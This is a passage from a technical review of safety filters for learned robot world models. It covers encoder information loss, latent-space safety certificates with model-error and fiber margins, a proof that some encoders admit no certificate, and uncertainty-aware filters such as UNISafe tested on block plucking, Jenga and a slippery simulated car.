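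Other training methods lose different information. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the robot has to steer one ball past another, freely moving ball. Distances between latent states tracked the position of the free ball (a rank correlation of 0.40) but not that of the steered ball (0.00), although avoiding a collision requires both. Adding a small network during training to recover the objects' positions from the latent state fixed this. *JEPA-Bisim* (Toso, Shadunts and colleagues, 2026) merges states that develop in similar ways, so that background changes don't disturb the planner. It omits the reward term that would separate states that develop alike but differ in value, so it could merge wax at 71 °C with wax at 73 °C, which behave almost identically and differ only in their safety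 label.

### What pretrained encoders change

A frozen, pretrained encoder doesn't learn from the prediction loss, so it can't drop information to make prediction easier. But its original training may already have removed information that safety depends on. DINOv2, for instance, learned to give similar features to altered versions of the same picture. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) notes that neither this training nor training for image reconstruction necessarily preserves what safety depends on.

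*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* compares five pretrained encoders with encoders trained from scratch. The researchers built filters for three simulated tasks and ran each for 50 episodes. The version of DINOv2 that summarises the whole image in one vector performed best overall. The table gives its average number of time steps in a failure state per episode, then the share of episodes that reached the goal.

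| Filter | Humanoid placing an apple in a bowl | Car among two obstacles | Safety Gymnasium car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 / 36% | 8.2 / 98% | 61.1 / 100% |
| Encoder frozen | 1.3 / 34% | 5.0 / 98% | 48.6 / 44% |
| Encoder fine-tuned for safety | 0.4 / 44% | 0.6 / 98% | 30.7 / 26% |

Fine-tuning lets the encoder keep learning while the safety value function is being trained. It reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons across encoders and tasks. In the Safety Gymnasium task, it also made most of the filters so cautious that the agent reached fewer goals. Without fine-tuning, the encoders trained from scratch did about as well as the pretrained ones or better. In the two-obstacle task, the frozen encoder that kept all of DINOv2's patch features, as DINO-WM does, led to slightly more violations than using no filter (9.8 against 8.2).

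Fine-tuning changes the latent states, so the latent dynamics learned earlier no longer fit them. The builder then has to either retrain the dynamics, which took one to two days per task and encoder in this study, or let the critic score actions without predicting the next state. The study also found that an encoder that works well for a failure classifier doesn't necessarily work well for a filter. The filter has to recognise when a collision has become unavoidable, which is harder than recognising a collision in an image.

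The choice of pretrained encoder also affects what the latent state keeps. In *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise similar world models on six encoders and found that encoders trained to capture the content of a scene preserved the effects of a robot's actions better than those trained to reproduce pixels. The sharpness of a model's predicted images was a poor guide to its other qualities. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) tested planners with the same type of predictor on corrupted or partly hidden images. The planners completed 83 of 180 episodes with one frozen encoder but only 1 with another. Neither study measured safety, but a safety filter is unreliable if its latent state loses information about the scene when a hand covers part of the camera's view.

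### Checks for a builder

A builder can run the following checks roughly in order of how much work they take. All of them need labels or a deliberate choice of what to vary, so they won't reveal a hazard that nobody has thought of.

1. Compute the mutual-information score for each sensor the robot will carry, using recordings that the encoder hasn't seen. If every score is low, add a sensor. If the robot can't carry one, use it during training and expect imprecise timing.
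2. Make scene pairs that differ only in the thing that decides whether an action is safe, such as the position of an obstacle. If the images differ but the latent states barely do, the encoder has dropped it. Fine-tuning, extra training on object positions or a separate encoder may bring it back.
3. Compare the remaining candidate encoders by their overlap, on the same recordings and with the same number of cells.
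4. Start the world model a few seconds before each recorded failure and count how often it predicts a safe outcome. Keep this figure separate from the overall accuracy, which easy cases dominate.
5. Calibrate the threshold, then measure how many safe actions the filter refuses and how many hazards of each kind it misses.
6. Trigger the safety policy on purpose, in conditions where a failure does no harm, and see whether it removes the danger. The wax filter with only a colour camera often took over in time and then left the pan on the hotplate.

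## When a guarantee in latent space holds for the physical system

A latent safety filter keeps positive a number that depends only on the latent state. The robot's owner wants a physical outcome, such as sweets staying in their bag. To guarantee that outcome, someone has to prove that a positive number implies a safe physical situation. Such a proof would cover every situation the robot can reach, whereas conformal calibration gives a probabilistic guarantee for hazards like those already collected.

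Let $x$ be the physical state, meaning everything about the robot and its surroundings that determines what happens next. Let $h(x)$ be the true safety, which is positive where the physical system is safe and negative where it isn't. For a cart on a track, $h$ could be the distance to the nearer end. A function $B$ of the latent state is a certificate if it never overstates true safety:

$$B(E(x)) \le h(x) \quad \text{for every physical state } x \text{ that the system can reach.}$$

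A positive $B$ then implies a positive $h$. The barrier condition from the earlier section doesn't ensure this. It only limits how fast $B$ may fall under the latent dynamics, so a function can satisfy it and still be positive during an accident.

A guarantee in latent space can fail on the physical system for two reasons. The latent dynamics may mispredict how the latent state changes, so that $B$ falls faster on the real robot than in an imagined rollout. The encoder may also map a safe and an unsafe physical state to the same latent state. The builder has to subtract a margin from $B$ for each problem.

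### The margin for model error

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out the cost of misprediction. They measure the model error $\mu$ as the largest distance between the latent state that really follows and the one that the latent dynamics $f$ predict:

$$\mu = \sup_x \left\| E(x') - f(E(x), a) \right\|,$$

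where $x'$ is the physical state that follows $x$ under the action $a$, and the controller chooses $a$ from the latent state alone. This is a worst case over a whole region of states. A training loss is an average over recordings, so it can be tiny while $\mu$ is large.

If $B$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a misprediction can lower it by at most $L\mu$ more than the barrier condition allows:

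$$B(E(x')) \ \ge\ (1-c)\,B(E(x)) - L\mu .$$

$B$ can therefore fall below zero, but by at most $L\mu/c$. Once it is negative, the barrier condition makes it recover at least a share $c$ of the deficit at every step, and at a deficit of $L\mu/c$ this recovery offsets the largest possible error, $L\mu$. With $L = 2$, $\mu = 0.01$ and $c = 0.2$, the margin is 0.1. Lowering $c$ to 0.05 raises the margin to 0.4, because a smaller $c$ makes the barrier fall more slowly but also allows it to recover more slowly. The same formula holds in continuous time if $\mu$ is an error in velocity and $c$ is a rate per second.

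This result limits $B$ but not yet $h$. To extend it to $h$, Lutkus and colleagues define a latent safe set, which excludes any latent state to which the encoder maps even one unsafe physical state. If every latent state with $B \ge -L\mu/c$ belongs to the latent safe set, a system that starts in this region stays safe indefinitely.

Checking this condition for a camera would require knowing, for each latent state, that no dangerous situation produces an image encoded as that state. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, object that Lutkus and colleagues provide no sound method for finding the region of latent space where their theory applies.

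### Two vehicles, and a pole on a cart

In a case study by Lutkus and colleagues, a controlled car had to stay at least 4.5 units away from another car. The physical state was six numbers, the position and heading of each car. They designed the encoder by hand to keep only the relative position and the controlled car's heading. A disturbance missing from the latent dynamics could add a speed of up to 1. The barrier was the distance between the cars minus a constant, so $L = 1$, and its rate was $c = 2$. The margin is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, so a barrier that reaches zero at a distance of 5 should keep the cars at least 4.5 units apart.

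The simulation confirmed this. The cars stayed far enough apart and the controlled car reached its target, even though the disturbance pushed the cars together at full strength and the task controller steered towards the other car's starting position. The encoder was harmless here because nothing it discarded affects the distance between the cars.

Lutkus and colleagues' other case study used a learned encoder, which compressed the four state variables of a cart balancing a pole into two numbers. The goal was stability, so they replaced the barrier with a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere, and shrinks at every step. Each step reduced its value to at most 85% of the previous one, with $L = 25.6$ and $\mu = 0.0183$. Model error can then keep the value as high as 25.6 × 0.0183/0.15, or about 3.1. The theory predicts that any value starting below 6.71 will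 fall to about 3.1. A direct calculation of the error's effect gave 1.93, so the general formula's result was about 60% too high. The researchers checked the conditions on a grid over approximate regions, which they say is not a rigorous verification.

The encoder maps a whole surface of physical states to the latent resting point, so even a Lyapunov value of zero wouldn't prove that the cart is at rest. The theory allows the cart to drift along that surface, although it settled in the simulation.

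### The margin for states that look the same

The October 2026 paper *Latent Safety Filters* calculates how much this kind of ambiguity limits a safety certificate. In its terminology, a fiber is the set of all physical states that share a latent state. The full and the empty opaque bottle from the rice experiment lie on one fiber if the encoder can't distinguish them. $B$ has a single value on the whole fiber, so a certificate can't be higher than the true safety of the most dangerous reachable state there.

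To measure the cost, choose one reference state $x_z$ on each fiber. The fiber margin is the furthest that true safety can fall below its value at the reference state while the latent state remains the same:

$$D(z) = \sup_{x \text{ on the fiber of } z} \bigl(h(x_z) - h(x)\bigr).$$

The builder also has to make sure that $B(z) \le h(x_z)$ on every fiber, so that $B$ is honest at least about the reference states. The two margins then combine into a floor for true safety:

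$$h(x) \ \ge\ B(z) - D(z) \ \ge\ -\left(\frac{L\mu}{c} + D_{\max}\right),$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest fiber margin. The proof is short. True safety at $x$ is at most $D(z)$ below its value at the reference state, and that value is at least $B(z)$. $B(z)$ itself never falls below $-L\mu/c$, by the argument of Lutkus and colleagues.

The floor is negative, so on its own it only limits how unsafe the system can become. To guarantee safety, the builder must subtract both margins from the barrier and enforce the result. The builder must then recheck the barrier condition, because there may be no action that satisfies it at the stricter boundary.

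### A worked example with one hidden variable

The paper illustrates the fiber margin with a system of two variables. The encoder keeps $z$ and discards $v$, and they change as follows:

$$\dot z = a, \qquad \dot v = z - r\,v, \qquad h = 1 - z - 0.5\,v .$$

The dots stand for rates of change, $a$ is the action and $r$ is the stability parameter. When $r$ is positive, the hidden variable moves towards $z/r$. The latent barrier is $B = 1 - z$, which does not depend on $v$. The latent dynamics are exact because $v$ does not affect $z$, so the model-error margin is zero.

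If the controller does nothing and $z$ stays at 0.5, the barrier value also stays at 0.5. The hidden variable starts somewhere between −0.5 and 0.8. With $r = 0.8$, it moves towards 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so it never exceeds 0.8. Taking $v = 0$ as the reference state, the fiber margin is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The system reaches this value if it starts at $v = 0.8$, so the bound is tight.

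Other values of $r$ change the physical outcome without affecting the barrier.

| Stability parameter $r$ | Limit of the hidden variable | Fiber margin | Lowest true safety | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| 0 or less | None | Infinite | No limit | 0.5 |

The limit of the hidden variable is harder to find in a more complicated system, so the paper gives a general formula. If the hidden variable starts within a distance $V_0$ of zero, other variables push it with a strength of at most $\kappa$, and it returns at a rate $r$, then it stays within $V_0 + \kappa/r$ of zero. For $r = 0.8$, this gives a limit of 0.8 + 0.5/0.8 = 1.425 in either direction, and a fiber margin of up to 0.5 × 2.85 = 1.425. That is more than three times the true margin and well above the barrier's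 value of 0.5, so the formula gives no guarantee for this system, even though the system is safe.

### A failure that no monitor can notice

When $r$ is negative, the hidden variable grows by itself. *Latent Safety Filters* uses this case to prove that some encoders allow no certificate. With $r = -1$, the proof goes as follows.

1. Let $z$ start at 0 and let the controller do nothing. Then $z$ stays at 0, and the hidden variable follows $\dot v = v$.
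2. In one run, $v$ starts at exactly 0. It stays there, and true safety is 1 forever.
3. In another run, $v$ starts at 0.01 and grows as $0.01\,e^t$. True safety falls below zero after 5.3 seconds and reaches about −109 after ten seconds.
4. The latent state and the action are 0 throughout both runs. The latent dynamics predict this correctly, so the prediction error is also zero in both.
5. A certificate has one fixed value at $z = 0$, and that value must never exceed true safety. In the failing run, true safety eventually falls below any number, so no value is low enough.
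6. A monitor that receives only latent states and actions gets the same input in both runs. If it raises an alarm in the failing run, it raises the same alarm at the same moment in the harmless one.

A larger network or a longer memory wouldn't help the monitor, because its input contains nothing that distinguishes the two runs. The builder has to change what information the encoder keeps. The result is consistent with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues. Every fiber in this system contains an unsafe state, so the latent safe set is empty and the theorem's condition can't hold.

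The same thing happens with a cart and pole if the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed, so a model can predict it perfectly without that information. The track ends 2 metres from the centre on each side. In two simulated runs, the pole started at a tilt of 0.1 radians. The first cart started at rest in the middle and left the track after 9.0 seconds. The second started 1.5 metres from the middle, rolling outwards at 0.5 metres per second, and left at the opposite end from the first after 1.8 seconds. The latent states, actions and prediction errors were identical in both runs, so an alarm based on them that sounded just in time for the second cart would sound more than seven seconds early for the first.

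### What makes a certificate possible again

The proof works only if some variable is hidden, unstable and able to reduce safety without limit.

If the hidden variable affects the latent state's motion even slightly, a monitor can in principle compute the hidden variable from that motion. Suppose the visible variable follows $\dot z = a + 0.01\,v$. Then $v = (\dot z - a)/0.01$, and dividing by 0.01 multiplies any measurement error in $\dot z$ by 100. If the hidden variable is stable, it stays within a band and the fiber margin is finite, as in the first row of the table.

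The remaining case is a hidden variable that grows without limit but has a bounded effect on safety. The paper replaces $0.5\,v$ in the example with $0.5\tanh(v)$, which never exceeds 0.5. The function $B = 0.5 - z$ always uses the worst possible value of this hidden term, so it never overstates true safety. It is therefore a certificate, even though $v$ still grows and the encoder still doesn't capture it. However, the filter has to keep $z$ at or below 0.5, when values up to 1 or more would often be safe.

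The same approach works for an opaque bottle, because its size limits how much rice it can hold. A filter can treat every bottle as full. Calibration made Kim and colleagues' camera-only filter do roughly this, and it refused most pours from empty bottles. But the approach is useful only if the hidden variable's largest possible effect on safety is smaller than the barrier's highest value. If the hidden variable could lower safety by 3 and the barrier never exceeded 1, the worst-case certificate would be negative everywhere and the filter would refuse everything.

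For linear systems, the paper gives a test that a builder can run before training any barrier. The builder finds the directions of the physical state that never affect the latent state and in which deviations grow by themselves, then checks whether true safety depends on any of them. The fiber margin is finite if it doesn't; otherwise, no continuous certificate exists. The result assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that no hidden direction is exactly on the border between growing and shrinking. Toso and colleagues prove that stabilising a linear system from its latent state has a stricter requirement, because the encoder must keep track of every direction in which deviations don't shrink by themselves. A safety certificate can ignore such a direction if the hazard doesn't depend on it.

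### Sixty learned encoders

In another experiment on the cart and pole, the researchers trained 60 small encoders to test whether the two margins are useful for comparing learned representations. Each encoder compressed the four true state variables into two numbers. Thirty plain encoders were trained only to make the latent motion predictable and to reproduce an expert controller's actions. The other thirty, the safety-trained encoders, were also trained so that a linear formula could recover the cart's position from the latent state. This reduced the typical error in the recovered position from 14 centimetres to 0.6 centimetres, and the safety-trained encoders imitated the expert as well as the plain ones did.

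The researchers built a barrier from the position each encoder recovered. The barrier's value could not exceed 1, and they called the bound usable if subtracting both margins from that maximum left a positive number. They excluded one plain encoder because it let the cart leave the track.

| | Plain encoders | Safety-trained encoders |
|---|---|---|
| Model error, average | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Model-error margin, average | 0.195 | 0.345 |
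| Fiber margin, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Model error didn't predict which encoders had a usable bound. It was somewhat higher on average for the safety-trained encoders, so a builder who chose the encoder with the most accurate latent dynamics could easily have picked a plain one. The fiber margins of the two groups, however, didn't overlap.

The table uses a barrier rate of 4. The number of safety-trained encoders with a usable bound was 3 at a rate of 1, 19 at a rate of 2 and 30 at a rate of 8. A higher rate reduces the model-error margin but leaves the fiber margin unchanged, so none of the plain encoders had a usable bound at any of these four rates.

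All 59 encoders in the comparison kept the cart on the track, so the usable bounds show only whether the theory could explain that success. In one run with the excluded encoder, however, the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier value was still 0.26. Even the 29 usable bounds are not certificates, because the researchers estimated both margins from a limited number of recorded states, and a worse state may exist on some fiber.

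### Checking a whole set of states

Imprecise sensors cause a related problem. A filter may find that the measured state is safe when the true state, a few centimetres away, is not. *From Points to Sets* therefore starts with a box of all the physical states that are compatible with the measurement and computes a region of latent space that is certain to contain all their encodings. The region is a zonotope, a shape formed by attaching line segments to a centre point. For a linear barrier with gradient $w$, the lowest value in the region has an exact formula:

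$$B_{\min} = B(\text{centre}) - \sum_j |w^\top g_j|,$$

where each $g_j$ is half of one segment. If the barrier is 0.05 at the centre and three segments can change it by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, its lowest value is −0.01, and the filter has to treat the situation as unsafe.

The researchers tested this on a simulated quadcopter carrying a load on a 0.8-metre rod through a gate 1.2 metres wide and high. The encoder compressed 16 state variables into eight numbers, and separate barriers covered vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the load's swing. The quadcopter got through the gate from all five starting conditions when the filter checked the whole set, but from only one when it checked just the measured state. Adding a fixed margin of 0.031 to the measured-state check raised this to two. In 4.1% of 3,324 barrier checks, the barrier was positive at the measured state but negative somewhere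 in the set.

The average difference between the two checks was 0.070 for vertical clearance and 0.006 for swing, so a single margin fits neither. The comparison isn't entirely fair to fixed margins, though, because 0.031 was the average difference over all the barriers and the largest was 0.094. A fixed margin of 0.094, or a separate one for each barrier, might have done better, but the paper reports neither.

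These results don't amount to a guarantee for the physical system. For vertical clearance, the filter allowed 0.36 for errors in the latent dynamics, but the proof would have required about 2.7, and the allowances for the other two barriers were also too small. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the improvement as empirical. Checking a set around the measurement also doesn't remove the need for a fiber margin, because a better sensor shrinks that set but not the fiber, whose width depends on the encoder.

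### From small systems to cameras

All the encoders in these transfer results take the physical state of a simulated system as input, which is at most 16 numbers. A filter for a bag of sweets starts from images, and Lutkus and colleagues leave control from images to future work. The October paper also assumes that the encoder depends only on the current state, whereas Dreamer's encoder has a memory.

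A larger obstacle is that computing the fiber margin requires the true state and a formula for true safety, and nobody has such a formula for a torn bag. Mootz and colleagues point out that yes-or-no safety labels can't replace the formula, because the margin then jumps to its maximum of 1 as soon as a single fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe state. It therefore can't be used to tell which of two imperfect encoders is better, so they count the overlap.

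Reed and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the encoder to a kind of neural network whose fibers are always connected. For each latent state, they compute a set of next latent states that covers what could follow from any physical state on the fiber, rather than predicting a single one. They then divide the latent space into cells and check every possible transition between them. What they prove in the latent space also holds for the original system, and they demonstrated the method on systems with up to 26 dimensions. The method requires measurements of the full state and hazards that form convex regions, and it can't certify a pretrained encoder such as DINOv2.

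Other researchers reverse the world model to generate a camera image from the physical state. The calculation then tracks the physical state itself, so no encoder can merge a safe state with an unsafe one unnoticed. But engineers have to write down the dynamics and the hazard, which is feasible for a braking car. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) did this for a car with two state variables and colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the possible starting states into 10,000 cells. After 550 hours of computation on a graphics processor, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Most of the rest still needed analysis, and they estimate that the full calculation would take about 3,600 hours.

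Akinwande and colleagues' image generator includes variation in conditions such as lighting. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves out this variation, so each physical state produces exactly one image. This makes proofs easier but covers fewer of the images a real camera might take. When a cell was too large for a proof, Geng, Li and colleagues split it along the state variable that most changes the controller's actions. For a cart and pole, this left 8.18% of the starting states undecided, compared with 21.88% when they halved the cells along every variable. In both studies, the proof applies to a controller that sees generated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to the real camera.

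Builders of image-based filters can still test the finished robot. Wang and colleagues describe methods that treat the certificate and the safety policy as a black box. The tester starts many runs from states where the certificate exceeds a chosen level, records which runs stay safe for a fixed time, and derives a bound that holds with high probability. Physical runs include the effects of model error and hidden variables, so the tester doesn't need to compute a margin for either. But the result applies only to similar starting conditions and to the length of the test. For example, the cart would pass every five-second run that began at rest in the middle of the track, even though it would leave the track four seconds later.

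## Handling a world model that is wrong

The margin for model error in the previous section requires a known limit on how wrong the latent dynamics can be, and nobody knows that limit for a world model trained on camera images. Such a model tends to be least accurate where it has the least data, and recordings of accidents are usually scarce. Researchers have therefore built filters that estimate the error, either from signs that a prediction is unreliable before the robot acts or from what the camera shows afterwards.

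### One wrong transition

In the five-state example, a fast lift of the bag always leads to tipping and then to a spill. Suppose the world model gets this one transition wrong and predicts that the arm can slow down in time, so that a slow lift follows the fast one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of the fast lift becomes

$$V(\text{fast lift}) = 0.1(0.6) + 0.9\min\{0.6,\ 0.8\} = 0.6 .$$

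| State | Value with the correct model | Value with one wrong transition |
|---|---|---|
| Bag at rest | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Slow lift | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fast lift | −0.732 | 0.6 |
| Tipping | −0.88 | −0.88 |
| Spilled | −1 | −1 |

Even a filter with a threshold of 0.4 now lets the arm start the fast lift, although the margin function and the other four values are still correct. Once the bag tips, the value drops to −0.88 and the safety policy takes over, but by then no action can prevent the spill.

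A world model does less damage when it wrongly predicts danger than when it wrongly predicts safety. If it wrongly predicted that a slow lift leads to tipping, the filter would reject a harmless lift. Wrongly predicting safety is worse because the safety value assumes the robot will take the best available action. If the model wrongly predicts that even one action avoids failure, a state where failure is unavoidable will look safe.

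A learned world model can predict a safe outcome for an unsafe action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* describes a simulated car that has to avoid a round region and a rectangular one, with a world model whose training recordings never show the car inside the rectangle. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into the rectangle, the car in the prediction jumped out to a safe spot. A value function trained on such predictions rates driving into the rectangle as harmless. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar bias in video world models. In test cases built from real incident reports and safety manuals, the models often played down or left out the severe outcomes of hazardous actions.

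### Treating unfamiliar transitions as failures

Junwon Seo, Kensuke Nakamura and Andrea Bajcsy, who described the jumping car, built a filter called UNISafe to deal with that problem. UNISafe counts a transition as a failure if the world model had too little relevant training data to predict it.

To measure experience, they trained an ensemble of five or ten small networks next to the finished world model. Each network learns from the same recordings to predict the next latent state, as a bell curve with a mean and a spread. The networks start from different random weights. Where there is plenty of data, training pulls their predictions together, and where there is none, they usually differ. UNISafe measures the disagreement as

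$$u = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \hat f_k\Bigr) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(\hat f_k),$$

where $\hat f_k$ is the prediction of network $k$ and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out a distribution is. If all networks predict the same broad range of outcomes, their average is equally broad and $u$ is zero. If each predicts something narrow but different, the average is much broader than any single prediction and $u$ is large. The formula therefore responds to missing knowledge and ignores ordinary randomness, such as the way a sweet bounces.

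The disagreement then becomes an extra state variable with its own margin:

$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\bigl\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon_u - u)\bigr\}.$$

Here $\epsilon_u$ is the cutoff for disagreement and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Above the cutoff, the margin is negative even if the predicted scene looks harmless. The rest of the method stays the same, so the value function is also negative in states from which the robot can't avoid an unfamiliar transition. In the bag example, if the networks disagree about what follows a fast lift and the resulting margin is −1, the value of the fast lift is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.84, and the filter blocks it again.

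UNISafe evaluates the transition (the current state and action together) because the predicted state alone can be misleading. The car's jump, for example, ends in a place that appears many times in the recordings. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy tested this with 1,000 drives that never entered two forbidden strips. The value function based on ensemble disagreement reached a balanced accuracy of 94%, compared with 78% for one based only on how unusual the predicted latent state was.

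### A cutoff calibrated on familiar data

The procedure sets the cutoff using held-out recordings. For each recording, it finds the level of disagreement that only a small share of steps exceed, then sorts these levels from lowest to highest. An experiment with the tower game Jenga used 30 recordings and two tolerances of 10%, one for the share of steps flagged in a recording and one for the chance that a new recording goes over that share. The cutoff was therefore the 28th lowest level (⌈0.9 × 31⌉ = 28). If a new recording comes from the same source, the filter flags at most 10% of its steps with a probability of at least 90%.

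This limits false alarms, whereas the calibration of Mootz and colleagues limits missed hazards. Limiting the number of missed unfamiliar transitions would require a sample of them, which the builder by definition does not have. Even a perfectly calibrated cutoff may therefore miss most unfamiliar transitions.

The calibrated cutoff worked well in the test with the forbidden strips. With it, the value function classified 5% of the unsafe states as safe and 7% of the safe states as unsafe. Raising the cutoff by 0.3 increased the share of unsafe states classified as safe to 56%, and lowering it by 0.3 increased the share of safe states classified as unsafe to 15%.

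UNISafe helps most when failures are missing from the recordings. In another test, the car had to avoid a round obstacle, and the recordings consisted of 1,000 careful drives plus a varying number of random ones.

| Random drives added | Balanced accuracy, plain latent filter | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 97% | 97% |

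With no random drives, the plain filter did no better than random guessing. With 500, the ensemble no longer made a difference. Moving out of the image was safe but unfamiliar, so the researchers also had to switch off the penalty for unfamiliar transitions whenever the car did this, which they detected from its true position. A real robot would not have that information, so it would also avoid unfamiliar places that are harmless.

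### Block plucking and Jenga

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The main comparison used a Dreamer agent as the task policy and 1,000 random starting arrangements. Other tests used an imitation policy trained on 200 safe demonstrations, and a harder version of the task with blocks of varying size, weight and friction. Each cell gives the share of runs that failed, then the share that ran out of time.

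| Task policy and blocks | No filter | Plain latent filter | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, standard | 41% / 1% | 30% / 1% | 20% / 8% |
| Imitation, standard | 44% / 4% | 51% / 7% | 15% / 28% |
| Dreamer, varied | 52% / 0% | 49% / 0% | 22% / 14% |
| Imitation, varied | 58% / 25% | 62% / 20% | 31% / 31% |

UNISafe had the fewest failures in every row and raised the share of safe completions compared with no filter, from 58% to 72% in the first row. It also left more runs unfinished, particularly with the imitation policy on standard blocks. In the standard task, UNISafe overrode the Dreamer agent on 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the plain filter. The plain filter increased failures with the imitation policy, presumably because its safety policy relied on escapes that existed only in the world model.

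In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to take a block out of a Jenga tower and put it on top. The world model learned from 720 recordings, only 90 of which showed a collapse, though a tower can collapse in many more ways. The researchers then replayed 50 recorded motions that had brought the tower down. It fell in 4 of the replays (8%) with UNISafe and in 41 (82%) with the plain filter, even though the plain filter had a higher threshold, 0.2 against 0.05, because its values were inflated. Every replayed motion was bound to fail, so the test doesn't measure how often UNISafe would have let a player finish a good move.

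UNISafe can also detect when its fallback is unreliable. If the safety policy's action also leads to disagreement above the cutoff, the robot stops and waits for a person, which only helps where standing still is safe. In the Jenga setup, a block of a new colour didn't trigger a stop, but a drastically changed scene did.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy also note that the world model can mispredict a familiar transition. Because the ensemble is separate from the world model, the ensemble's networks may agree where the world model is wrong. The M&M's that spilled under the original filter may be an example. If the encoder represents their bag much like a Skittles bag, networks trained only on Skittles bags would probably agree about how it will tip.

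### When the ensemble agrees on a wrong prediction

Later studies found that agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested recurrent state-space models, the kind UNISafe uses, on four simulated movement tasks. They started 50-step imagined rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar states and compared the predicted body positions with those the simulator produced for the same actions.

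The prediction error grew steadily from both familiar and unfamiliar states, but the disagreement between the networks did not. It stayed low from familiar states, and from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the rollouts drifting towards regions with plenty of training data, where the networks agree because they have all learned the same thing. Their evidence for the drift is a set of two-dimensional projections, which they treat as an observation and not a definitive finding. In models that predict joint angles and speeds directly, by contrast, the predictions became unstable and the disagreement stayed high.

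Rewards were also higher in the imagined rollouts than in the simulator. The study didn't test safety values, but the same drift could inflate them. For example, if most recordings show a bag that stays upright, an imagined bag that starts to tip may drift back towards upright.

UNISafe partly protects against this because its safety value is a minimum over the rollout. If the disagreement at the first unfamiliar step exceeds the cutoff, the value stays negative even if the disagreement later vanishes. The protection fails when a large error builds up over many steps that each look familiar.

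In a driving study, *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam trained a simple classifier to detect obstacles from latent states. On states updated with camera images, it scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On imagined states, its score fell to 0.71 within 15 steps, so the latent dynamics were gradually losing information about the obstacle. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.52 as an obstacle detector and gave no warning. The planner avoided no obstacles unless it received their true coordinates. The study covers only one training run. Ensembles also aren't designed to detect obstacles, so the 0.52 mainly shows that disagreement can't make up for the lost information.

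### Comparing predictions with what the camera shows

John Cao and Somil Bansal of Stanford University measure the error directly. Their filter, described in *When World Models Lie*, predicts the next latent state, waits for the next image, and computes the distance between the prediction $\hat z_t$ and the state $z_t$ that the encoder infers from the image:

$$e_t = \left\| z_t - \hat z_t \right\| .$$

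The filter then proceeds as follows at every step.

1. It adds $e_t$ to the record of past errors.
2. Adaptive conformal inference, the method behind ACoFi's threshold, turns the record into a radius $q_{t+1}$, which grows after a surprise and shrinks while predictions are accurate.
3. The world model predicts the next latent state $\hat z_{t+1}$ under the task policy's action.
4. A gradient search looks for the lowest safety value within that radius:

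$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z-\hat z_{t+1}\| \,\le\, \min(q_{t+1},\,q_{\max})} V(z).$$

5. If $\bar V$ is at or below the threshold, the safety policy takes over.

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, the value falls by up to 0.8 per unit of distance, and the threshold is 0.15. With a radius of 0.1 around the predicted state, the value could be as low as 0.42, so the action passes. If a few bad predictions widen the radius to 0.5, the value could be as low as 0.1, so the filter intervenes.

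The cap $q_{\max}$ on the search radius keeps the search from reaching latent vectors that correspond to no real scene. Like UNISafe's cutoff, it is set using held-out recordings. At the start of a run, before any errors are recorded, the filter sets the radius to $q_{\max}$, so it begins cautiously.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the error exceeds the radius. With the settings of their hardware test, the limit is 45% of the steps plus 17 more, and it holds with a probability of at least 75%. After 170 steps, or 11 seconds, the limit is 55% of the steps. The proof covers only distances in latent space. The value function still comes from the wrong world model, so the search finds a danger only if some state within the radius already has a low value.

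### The slippery car

To separate unfamiliarity from error, Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car at normal speed, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The plain filter, UNISafe and ACoFi all let the car hit an obstacle, but the new filter steered it away. They show individual drives for this test and report no collision rate.

The disagreement among the networks in UNISafe's ensemble stayed below the cutoff until the collision. A map of the disagreement across the whole area showed no noticeable difference between the slippery zone and its surroundings. The networks had all learned from cars at normal speed, so they all made the same wrong prediction of a normal step.

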